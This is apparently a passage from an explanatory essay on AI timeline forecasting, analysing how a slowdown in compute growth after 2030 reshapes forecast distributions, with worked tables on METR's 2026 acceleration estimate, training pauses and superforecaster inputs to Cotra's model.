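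Software progress could accelerate on its own if better software made AI a better researcher quickly enough. Suppose research output is proportional to S^r, where S is the level of software and compute and staff are held fixed. If the research needed for each percentage gain in S rises in proportion to S^β, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(r−β). Progress then accelerates if r is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. With β at 0.65, each order of magnitude of software progress takes 1.4 times as long as the one before if r is 0.5, but only 0.7 times as long if r is 0.8. In Kwa's model, r is never above about 0.23 and β is never below 0.3, so software alone cannot set off runaway growth.

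The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less once a project runs short of compute for experiments, but better taste can still help because it makes each experiment yield more. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. The simulations range from superintelligence within months of full research automation to an acceleration that fades until developers obtain more compute.

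The next table puts the two effects together for a period after the bend, when physical compute adds 0.20 OOM a year.

| Algorithmic progress after the bend | OOM per year from algorithms | Total g | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3x a year | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Falls in proportion to compute growth | 0.14 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Falls in proportion, but AI doubles it | 0.27 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
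| Continues at 3x a year, and AI doubles it | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.9 |

In the last row, AI offsets the slowdown almost exactly for as long as the doubling lasts. In the third row, it makes up for less than half of what algorithmic progress lost.

### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

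The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Part of the estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that public models alone could pass for a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

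METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

If each point on the index always takes the same number of OOM, we can convert these speed-ups into growth rates. We start from the earlier rate of 1.18 OOM a year and keep physical compute's contribution at 0.70.

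| Speed-up | Total g | Algorithms must supply | Months per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.48 (3x a year) | 10 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.65 | 0.95 (9x) | 7 |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 2.36 | 1.66 (46x) | 5 |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 3.54 | 2.84 (about 700x) | 3 |

Because only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to speed up by a larger factor than the total growth rate, g. Doubling g requires algorithmic progress to be three and a half times as fast as before. An improvement of 700x a year is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt either the high figure or the assumed conversion from index points. The all-developer figure is the more cautious choice for forecasting when anyone will reach a milestone, although a single leading company could get there first.

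Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion because, as METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration may also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. METR thinks such factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

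Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model. In that version, capability growth should double only if growth in research compute doubles, and METR rules out faster growth in training compute. Growth in experimental compute might have sped up instead, but a simpler reading is that labor, new methods or both matter more than they do in the model. Slower compute growth would probably still slow algorithmic progress, though perhaps less than proportionally.

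OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much sharper break, the sevenfold change that Cotra and Denain measured. The timing fits gw's explanation that the break came from a backlog of research. The break coincides with a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

Capability measures give another reason not to multiply g by seven. OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while two capability indices do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Loss also does not reflect gains from post-training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against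 a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

OpenAI's data may still be an early sign of a larger change. Lorica reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. For now, a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times is a better-supported adjustment to g than any inferred from the loss curve alone.

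### Why losing six weeks may cost three days

Late in 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last six weeks or more and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

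The AI Futures Project estimates a far smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. If all growth in effective compute, at 1.18 OOM a year, stopped for six weeks, the company would lose 0.14 OOM and every later date would move back by six weeks. If only the growth from physical compute stopped, at 0.70 OOM a year, the loss would be 0.08 OOM, or about 25 days. A delay of two to three days corresponds to less than 0.01 OOM.

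The difference arises because the delay interrupts one training run while the inputs to later runs keep growing. A run that starts in January can use chips and algorithms that were not available in November. Lorica relays a related concern from Anthropic about limits on pretraining, which is that developers could use the time to find better training methods or get more out of reinforcement learning.

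Rules that slow the research itself cause longer delays. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The delays below are medians from the AI Futures Project's modeling, as Lifland reports them, for waiting periods that apply throughout the acceleration.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
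|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period after each new model delays the AI that does the research, and these delays accumulate from one generation to the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are not longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. All these figures come from versions of one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

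A lasting slowdown in chip purchases leaves researchers with fewer chips for both experiments and later training runs, whereas postponing a run leaves the existing chips available for both. Each year of slower growth adds to the shortfall, and only faster algorithmic progress can make up for it.

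## How a slowdown gives a long tail and sometimes two peaks

When growth is steady, the date distribution has the same shape as the requirement distribution. If growth slows, the shapes differ, because each year after the slowdown covers fewer orders of magnitude and so has less probability. The requirements not yet reached are then spread over many more years.

### Probability per year

Let x(t) be the OOM that developers have gained by time t. As before, p(t) is the slope of F(x(t)), so by the chain rule:

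p(t) = f(x(t)) × g(t)

The probability per year is the probability per OOM at the current level of compute times the number of OOMs crossed per year. If the probability is 10% per OOM, growth of 1 OOM a year gives 10% a year, and growth of 0.2 OOM a year gives 2%.

Compute does not jump at the bend, so f is the same just before and just after it. If g suddenly falls to a fifth of its value, the yearly probability does too, even though the milestone is no harder to reach. The total probability beyond the bend is unchanged, but it is now spread over five times as many years, which produces the long tail.

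### Two forecasts with the same bend

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 and by 0.2 OOM a year after that. The bend, where growth slows, is then 4 OOM above today's largest run. One forecaster uses the broad requirement distribution from the steady-growth example, with a mean of 5 OOM and a standard deviation of 3, cut off at zero. Another is more confident that the milestone is far away and uses a mean of 7 OOM and a standard deviation of 1.5.

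| | Broad (mean 5, deviation 3) | Narrow (mean 7, deviation 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability before the bend | 34% | 2% |
| Yearly rate just before the bend | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Yearly rate just after the bend | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Highest rate after the bend | 2.8%, start of 2036 | 5.3%, start of 2046 |
| 10th percentile date | 2028.8 | 2036.4 |
| Median date | 2036.9 | 2046.0 |
| 90th percentile date | 2055.6 | 2055.6 |

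The broad forecast has one visible peak, at the end of 2030, and then a plateau. Its yearly rate stays between 2.6% and 2.8% until 2041 and is still 1.7% in 2051. With steady growth of 1 OOM a year, its 90th percentile would have been 2035.9. The slowdown moves that percentile almost 20 years later and leaves the 10th percentile unchanged.

The narrow forecast has two peaks. Its rate climbs to 3.6%, drops to 0.7%, then returns to 3.6% in 2039 and reaches a higher peak in 2046.

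These rates apply at a single moment, so the change looks smaller in a chart of whole calendar years. The broad forecast puts 12.3% of its probability on 2030 and 2.7% on 2031, while the narrow one puts 1.9% and 0.8% on those years.

### When a second peak appears

When the requirement distribution f has one peak and compute growth slows suddenly, p(t) drops at the bend. If f is still rising there, p(t) then climbs to a second peak when compute reaches the most likely requirement. If f has already peaked, p(t) was falling before the bend and keeps falling after it, so the forecast has one peak and a tail.

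The broad distribution meets the condition, since the bend at 4 OOM comes before its mean of 5, but f rises by only 6% between those points, too little to notice on a graph. For the narrow distribution, f rises more than sevenfold between 4 and 7 OOM, which outweighs the fivefold drop in g.

For a normal distribution, f at the mean is e^(z²/2) times f at the bend, where z is the number of standard deviations between them. If growth falls by a factor of k, the later peak is the higher one when:

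z > √(2 ln k)

For a fivefold drop in growth, the threshold is 1.79 standard deviations below the mean. Only 3.6% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so when the two peaks are equally high, the early one is narrow and contains little of the probability. If growth only halves, the threshold is 1.18 standard deviations and the early peak can contain up to 12%.

A fivefold drop is also steeper than the evidence suggests. The growth rates estimated earlier imply a 1.7-fold drop if algorithmic progress keeps its pace, or a 3.5-fold drop if it slows in proportion to compute.

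A gradual slowdown needs a more general condition. Taking logarithms of the density formula and differentiating gives the proportional rate of change of p, where g′ is the yearly change in g:

p′/p = g × (slope of ln f) + g′/g

The first term is positive while f is rising, and the second is negative while growth is slowing. So p(t) falls while:

−g′/g² > slope of ln f

The left side is the proportional decline in the growth rate per OOM, and the right side is the proportional rise in f per OOM. A second peak requires the left side to exceed the right for a while and then fall below it again before f reaches its maximum. So growth has to settle at its new rate before compute reaches the most likely requirements.

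The next table applies this to the narrow distribution. In each row, growth starts to fall at the beginning of 2031 and ends at 0.2 OOM a year.

| How growth falls from 1 to 0.2 | Early peak | Low point between peaks | Late peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.6%, end of 2030 | 0.7%, start of 2031 | 5.3%, start of 2046 |
| Evenly over two years | 5.5%, end of 2031 | 2.6%, start of 2033 | 5.3%, start of 2042 |
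| Evenly over five years | 12.8%, mid-2033 | none | none |

During the five-year decline, developers gain another 3 OOM and reach the most likely requirement just as growth settles, so no second peak forms. A gradual decline is also more realistic, because lead times lengthen as projects grow.

### Two peaks in the requirement itself

A date distribution can also have two peaks because the distribution of required compute has two. A forecaster might think that current methods will probably work with about 2 OOM more compute, but that the alternative needs about 8 if they fail. With equal weight on each and a standard deviation of 1 OOM around both, steady growth of 1 OOM a year gives peaks of about 20% a year at the start of 2029 and the start of 2035, with a low of 0.4% a year between them at the start of 2032.

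A forecaster can check whether a second peak comes from the slowdown or from the compute requirement by recalculating the dates with a constant growth rate. The peak disappears if the slowdown caused it and remains if the requirement did.

The cause of the two peaks matters when expectations about growth change. If new funding restores growth to 1 OOM a year soon after the bend, the narrow forecast loses its low point, because those years had little probability only while developers were crossing few OOM. In the forecast with two likely requirements, faster growth shortens the gap between the peaks but does not fill it, since the forecaster still thinks a requirement around 5 OOM is improbable.

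### "This decade or bust"

The density formula underlies a well-known argument that advanced AI is more likely to arrive while compute is growing quickly. Carl Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave an early version in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Shulman, the compute used in machine learning grew by more than 20 OOM after 1952, and nearly half of that growth came after 2010, when it was about four times as fast as before. He proposed starting with roughly equal probability on every OOM between an amount that is obviously too small, such as what a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, and the amount that evolution used. If the current expansion covers half of the remaining range in about ten years, those years should get about half of the remaining probability.

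If each of the N remaining OOM is equally likely, the formula becomes p(t) = g/N. Grok 4's training run is worth about 10^29.6 FLOP in 2020 terms, counting algorithmic progress since then, and Cotra's median for the evolution hypothesis is 10^41, so N is 11.4. Growth of 1 OOM a year gives a probability of 8.7% a year, or 35% in total by the bend. After the bend, the probability is 1.7% a year for 37 years. The most likely years are all before 2031, but the median is in 2039.

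Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the conclusion about the most likely year in an addendum to Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or of anyone else who can work remotely.) He had been skeptical of early dates because it seemed arbitrary to put so much probability on this decade. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty should be over OOM of effective compute rather than years. By his estimate, this decade covers more than 10 OOM, whereas Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 OOM a decade even at its best. If each OOM is equally probable, this decade gets about seven to ten times as much probability as a decade of Moore's law at its best.

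Aschenbrenner expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, although he considered the pace of algorithmic progress in that period very hard to predict. He thought people could reasonably disagree about the median year for AGI, depending on how hard they think it is to build, but that everyone should put the most likely year around the end of the 2020s.

That last step is too strong. If the requirement is normally distributed and growth suddenly falls by a factor of k, the most likely date comes before the slowdown only if the bend is less than √(2 ln k) standard deviations below the mean. The broad forecast easily meets this condition, but the narrow one doesn't, and its most likely date is in 2046. If growth falls by a factor of only 1.7, the limit is about one standard deviation. Someone who is fairly confident that the requirement is far away can accept everything Aschenbrenner says about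 growth and still think a late date is most likely.

Patel made the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He summed it up as "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant a lower probability for each later year. Training compute had been growing more than 4x a year. He thought that rate could not continue past 2030, and that progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms.

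Patel also described AGI timelines as "very lognormal", meaning that the curve has an early peak and a long tail. A normal distribution over OOM becomes a lognormal distribution over years if the growth rate is inversely proportional to elapsed time, so that each doubling of elapsed time adds the same number of OOM. Then −g′/g² stays constant while the slope of ln f keeps falling, so p(t) can turn downward only once and the lognormal forecast has no second peak.

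### Early peaks in published forecasts

The best-known example of an early mode (the most likely date) with a later median is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the single most likely. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts the April 2025 medians for AGI at 2028 for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved.

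A critic of the AI 2027 timelines model varied its assumption about how long a task current AI can do, and the medians ranged from 2027 to 2035 while the mode stayed around 2027 or 2028. Lifland found this reasonable because he expected compute and algorithmic progress to slow around 2029, when investment and the number of researchers could no longer grow as fast.

The critic explained the shared mode differently. In 40% to 45% of the simulations, the length of task that AI can do grows faster and faster and becomes infinite within ten doublings, almost regardless of its starting length. Lifland later agreed that the model behaves unreasonably when the starting length is very short. The shared mode is therefore weak evidence for the effect of slower growth, because the assumed acceleration would have kept it early anyway.

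Kokotajlo's more recent forecast has a similar shape. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the peak is in 2028, with only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term, which gives a rough yearly rate:

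| Period | Total probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | about 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | about 9% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | about 3% |

The rate falls by almost two-thirds after 2033. Either slower growth in compute or a requirement distribution that has passed its peak would produce such a fall, and we can't distinguish them from the dates alone.

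Ord finds the same shape, with one peak and a long right tail, in several other forecasts, including his own, which has a median of 2038. They lack a second peak partly because of how people draw these curves. Matthew Barnett drew the distribution in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* (2023) with sliders on the forecasting site Metaculus. He wanted very little probability before 2027 and a rapid rise afterward, which was hard to draw with the sliders. He first gave transformative AI a 2% chance before 2030, but his eventual compromise gave it 18%. Sliders that make one steep rise hard to draw are unlikely to produce a drop followed by a second rise.

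### If the missing ingredient is an idea

The argument for an early peak assumes that progress toward the milestone depends on effective compute. If the milestone instead depends on an idea that takes researchers years to find, slower compute growth might not lower the yearly probability. Ord makes a related criticism in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), where the first of 14 common mistakes is assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing.

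We can't tell from past progress whether to forecast new capabilities by years elapsed or by compute added. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates that a major new capability, such as mastering complex games or using language well, has arrived about once every three years, or once every three OOM of compute. These rates have been nearly equivalent because compute grew by about 1 OOM a year. If growth slowed to 0.2 OOM a year, the next capability would take three years if progress depends on time, but 15 if it depends on compute.

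One candidate for the missing idea, from Patel's essay, is the ability to keep learning on the job as people do. He thinks the lack of it is the main weakness of current models, and he saw no obvious way to add it. He gave even odds that AI would have it by 2032, which is after the fast growth that his "this decade" argument relies on ends. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that companies would have little reason to train so many separate skills into their models if a human-like learner were close.

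Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on the June essay that a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3×10^23 FLOP, far less than the largest training runs use. If developers could build a system that learned as efficiently as people do with similar compute, they would already have more than enough compute to train it. Either that kind of learning takes much more computation in a machine, or developers lack something other than compute.

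Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the missing ingredient is compute and a 50% chance that it is an idea. Starting in 2027, the idea has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Around the time compute growth slows, this possibility adds about 2 percentage points a year to the combined forecast.

| | Just before the bend | Just after | Late peak |
|---|---|---|---|
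| Narrow, compute only | 3.6% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| Narrow, half compute and half idea | just under 4% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Broad, compute only | 13.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Broad, half compute and half idea | about 9% | 3.4% | none |

The constant chance fills much of the trough. In the narrow forecast, the drop at the bend shrinks from fivefold to about 1.6-fold, and the later peak is lower and less distinct.

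A larger yearly chance fills more of the trough. Patel's even odds over seven years correspond to about 9% a year, which would fill more of it. Davidson's 2021 method gives a much smaller chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* describes the method as treating each calendar year as one trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and the forecaster lowers the estimate of that chance after each failure. In his central case, the first trial, in 1956, has a 1/300 chance of success, and after n failures the next has a chance of 1/(300 + n). For 2027 that is about 0.27%, too little to fill even the narrow forecast's trough. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found that counting trials in compute or in researchers' working years, instead of calendar years, made AGI by 2036 two to four times as likely.

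The chance is also constant only if the search for ideas is independent of compute, which is doubtful when researchers test ideas with large experiments and AI does part of the work. One of AI 2027's authors replied to Patel that on-the-job learning would probably arrive soon after AI became a superhuman programmer, because algorithmic progress would then speed up. He put the even-odds date at the end of 2028 instead of 2032. If he is right, the timing of the idea does depend on compute growth, and most of its probability also belongs before the slowdown.

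Engineering delays also make the trough shallower. If turning sufficient compute into the milestone takes zero to four years, with every delay equally likely, some systems whose compute was available before the bend arrive after it. For the narrow forecast, the drop from 3.6% to 0.7% becomes a barely visible dip from 1.3% to 1.2% around 2034.

### Updating after the bend

If growth slows on schedule and nobody has reached the milestone, the forecaster rules out every requirement up to 4 OOM and rescales the rest, as with steady growth. The consequences are quite different, though, because growth is now slower.

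| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2030, if not reached earlier | 15.6% | 1.9% |
| Chance in 2031, if not reached earlier | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Median date, as of the start of 2027 | 2036.9 | 2046.0 |
| Median date, as of the start of 2031 | 2043.2 | 2046.2 |

In the broad forecast, if four years pass without success, the median moves more than six years later and the expected wait grows from 9.9 years to 12.2. At a steady 1 OOM a year, the expected wait would have shrunk from 5.2 years to 2.4. The 80% interval narrows only from 27 years to 25, because the remaining OOM now take so long to cross.

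The narrow forecast hardly changes, because only 2% of its probability fell before the bend. Someone who holds it should not treat a 2031 without success as a sign that AI has stalled. Their estimate of the yearly chance of success, given none so far, should rise to about 5% in 2040 and more than 10% in 2046. The broad forecast's yearly chance also rises, but only from 4% to about 7% by 2041.

Failure by the start of 2031 also changes the probability that an idea was missing all along, which starts at 50% in the mixed forecast. If an idea is missing, there is an 81% chance that it won't have arrived by then. Under the broad compute forecast, there is a 66% chance that compute will still be insufficient, so failure raises the probability of a missing idea to 55%. Under the narrow forecast, that chance is 98%, so failure lowers the probability of a missing idea to 45%.

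Each year after compute growth slows also provides less evidence than a year before the slowdown. In a summary of Davidson's method, Open Philanthropy says a trial can be a doubling of compute instead of a calendar year. A year of growth at 1 OOM contains 3.3 doublings, and a year at 0.2 OOM contains two-thirds of one. A forecaster who counts doublings should therefore lower the chance of success per doubling about as much after five years without success in the 2030s as after one in the late 2020s.

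## Why small disagreements can move the median by decades

People usually quote a forecast's median date. If the forecaster expects compute growth to slow, each OOM takes several years late in the forecast, so assumptions that would hardly matter at steady growth can change that date a lot.

### What one OOM is worth

Let m be the median requirement, in OOM above today's largest run. The median date T comes when developers have gained m OOM. If a second forecaster puts the median requirement Δm higher, compute has to cover the extra distance at whatever speed it has by then:

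shift in the median date ≈ Δm / g(T)

Near the median, a one-OOM disagreement about the compute requirement shifts the date by 1/g years, where g is the growth rate of compute, in OOMs per year, at the median date. People can easily use today's g by mistake. Because that is about 1 OOM per year, a tenfold disagreement about the requirement then looks like a one-year disagreement about the date. This is right for a median in 2029 but can be badly wrong for one in 2040, if growth has slowed by then.

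The running example shows the size of the effect, with growth of 1 OOM a year until the bend at the start of 2031. Only the mean of the requirement changes from row to row. Its standard deviation is again 3 OOM, and it is again cut off at zero.

| Mean requirement (OOM) | Median, no bend | Median, 0.2 OOM a year after the bend | Median, 0.1 OOM a year after the bend | Probability by start of 2031 |
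|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030.6 | 2030.6 | 2030.6 | 56% |
| 4 | 2031.3 | 2032.7 | 2034.4 | 45% |
| 5 | 2032.2 | 2036.9 | 2042.8 | 34% |
| 6 | 2033.1 | 2041.4 | 2051.9 | 24% |
| 7 | 2034.0 | 2046.2 | 2061.4 | 15% |

Without a bend, raising the mean from 3 to 7 OOM delays the median by about three and a half years. The delay grows to almost 16 years with a late rate of 0.2 OOM per year, and to 31 years with a late rate of 0.1. Each extra OOM adds slightly less than the full five or ten years, because cutting the curve off at zero raises the median more when the mean is low.

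A disagreement of four OOM, a factor of 10,000, is small compared with the 13 OOM spanned by the medians of Cotra's biological hypotheses. The growth rate after the bend matters more. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, that rate is 0.34 OOM a year by the earlier estimate, and four OOM would separate the medians by nine years. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the gap is only five years. A gap of decades requires either a very slow rate after the bend or a larger disagreement about the required compute.

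Forecasters can also agree on the compute requirement but disagree about late growth. With a mean requirement of 7 OOM, late growth rates of 0.2 and 0.1 OOM per year (1.58x and 1.26x) give medians 15 years apart. No data from the 2020s can settle which rate will hold in the 2040s.

The bend magnifies even a disagreement about growth before it. The two rates that recent evidence best supports are 0.95 and 1.18 OOM a year. With a mean requirement of 5 OOM and no bend, they give medians about a year apart. With a bend at the start of 2031 and growth of 0.2 OOM a year afterward, the medians are 2037.9 and 2033.3. Four years at the lower rate leave developers 0.92 OOM further from the requirement, and closing that gap at 0.2 OOM a year takes 4.6 years.

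### When to report a probability instead

The probabilities in the last column of the table change much less than the medians. Each extra OOM lowers the probability of having enough compute by the start of 2031 by about 10 percentage points. The difference between 56% and 15% is still important, but it seems smaller than a gap of decades between medians. The probabilities are also the same for every late rate, because they depend only on growth before the bend.

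The median is unstable because a slowdown leaves so little probability in each year. If a change in assumptions moves some probability from before the median to after it, then:

shift in the median date ≈ probability moved / p(T)

With a mean of 5 OOM, the yearly probability around the median is about 2.8%, so moving 5 percentage points of probability past the median delays it by almost two years. If the median fell just before the bend, where the yearly probability is 13.2%, the same change would delay it by less than five months.

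A forecaster whose median falls after the bend should therefore lead with the cumulative probability by a date at or before the bend. This is also more useful to readers who must make decisions in the next few years, since knowing whether the median is 2043 or 2052 helps them little. A median well before the bend is stable enough to report by itself.

For later periods, reporting several probabilities is better than reporting one date, although the probabilities also depend on how fast compute grows in those years. With a mean requirement of 5 OOM, halving that growth rate from 0.2 to 0.1 OOM per year lowers the probability of reaching the required compute by 2050 from 82% to 60% and makes the median about six years later.

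### The superforecasters' growth rates in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, provided the clearest published case of growth rates moving the median while the compute requirement stays fixed. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement distribution but replaced her inputs for price, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' median forecasts. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

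| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 for 2025, raised to 3.8×10^18 in 2022 | 7×10^17 for 2024 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

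(The doubling time of two years used earlier is Cotra's estimate for 2025 to 2040. The table has the single figure that Hadshar took from her model.)

The "most aggressive" row combines the superforecasters' low estimates for hardware prices with their high estimates for spending and algorithms, and the "most conservative" row does the reverse.

| Inputs | Enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
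|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The median moves 40 years, while the probability by 2030 falls by 5 percentage points and the probability by 2100 by 18. The inputs from the tournament's experts are about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' are, but they produce similar outputs to the superforecasters'. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs, which give 51% by 2050, produce a higher probability than Cotra's own.

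Part of the shift comes from a lower starting point. Multiplying the superforecasters' price and spending figures gives 2.5×10^25 FLOP for the largest run around 2025. That is 1.2 OOM below the starting point implied by Cotra's inputs from 2020, when she gave her median of 2050. Hadshar instead compares the superforecasters' price figure with Cotra's 2022 estimate, which has about ten times as many FLOP per dollar. That estimate would put Cotra's starting point at 3.8×10^27 FLOP, 2.2 OOM above the superforecasters'.

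The rest comes from slower growth. By 2050 the differences add up to:

| Reason for having less physical compute in 2050 | OOM |
|---|---|
| Lower starting values | 1.2 |
| Slower fall in the price of compute | 1.2 |
| Slower growth in spending | 1.8 |
| Total | 4.2 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, falling prices add 0.073 OOM of physical compute a year and rising spending adds 0.036, for a total of 0.11. At that rate, one OOM takes a little over nine years, so closing a 4.2 OOM gap takes 38 years. Faster algorithmic progress could shorten this to about 31 years. Both figures are close to the published shift of 40 years, given how much of Cotra's model this calculation omits. The lower starting values account for about 11 years of the delay, and slower growth accounts for most of the rest. With Cotra's 2022 price estimate as the starting point instead, the lower starting values would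 account for 20 years.

### Why faster algorithmic progress did not help

Algorithms were the one input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra. Their halving time of 1.6 years is 0.19 OOM a year, compared with her 0.09 to 0.15. At first this nearly makes up for their slower growth in physical compute, with total growth of 0.30 OOM a year compared with Cotra's 0.36 to 0.42.

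Cotra's model, however, limits the total gain from better algorithms to between 2 and 5 OOM, depending on the biological hypothesis. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the most weight, the limit is 3 OOM. At the superforecasters' rate, algorithmic progress reaches that limit in 16 years, by about 2041, and total growth then drops to 0.11 OOM a year. The median in their version of the model comes almost 50 years after this slowdown. Cotra's slower rates reach the same limit between 2045 and 2060. By 2090 the algorithmic gain is 3 OOM in either case, so how fast it arrived makes no difference.

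A robustness check by Hadshar is consistent with this. Hadshar estimated that Cotra had lengthened the halving times she found in the literature by a factor of about 1.7, and applied the same factor to the superforecasters' halving time, raising it from 1.6 to 2.72 years. The outputs hardly changed, and algorithms would still gain 3 OOM by the early 2050s.

The limit on algorithmic progress deserves more scrutiny than the rate, at least for late dates. At 3x a year, the rate Epoch AI found for language models, algorithms would gain 3 OOM in a little over six years. Updating only the rate in Cotra's model would bring forward the early dates but barely change the late ones.

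### Inputs that events overtook

The superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By 2023, the largest training run had cost more than they expected for 2024, and FLOP per dollar was above the top of their 90% range. Cotra's 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar was also too low, though her 2022 revision was closer.

Her two errors for 2025 largely cancelled. The largest training run that year probably cost less than the $1 billion she projected, but each dollar bought more compute than she estimated in 2020. Her original inputs imply a run of 4×10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26. The superforecasters' inputs imply that a run of that size would have come in 2037.

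The spending forecast was the furthest off, and Hadshar finds that it contributed more than any other input to the difference in dates. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. Training costs have recently grown 3.5x a year, and at that rate the same increase takes less than two years.

Many of the superforecasters estimated what a training run cost at the time and then applied a modest multiplier. Some used outdated hardware prices, so their predictions of future prices were higher than prices already available. Cotra instead asked how much a company with a strong reason to build a transformative model could spend. She considered the cash and market value of the largest technology companies, estimated about $100 billion for a final training run in 2040, and worked backward from there. Her method relied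 on more assumptions that could be wrong, but unlike modest extrapolation from current costs, it allowed for an investment boom.

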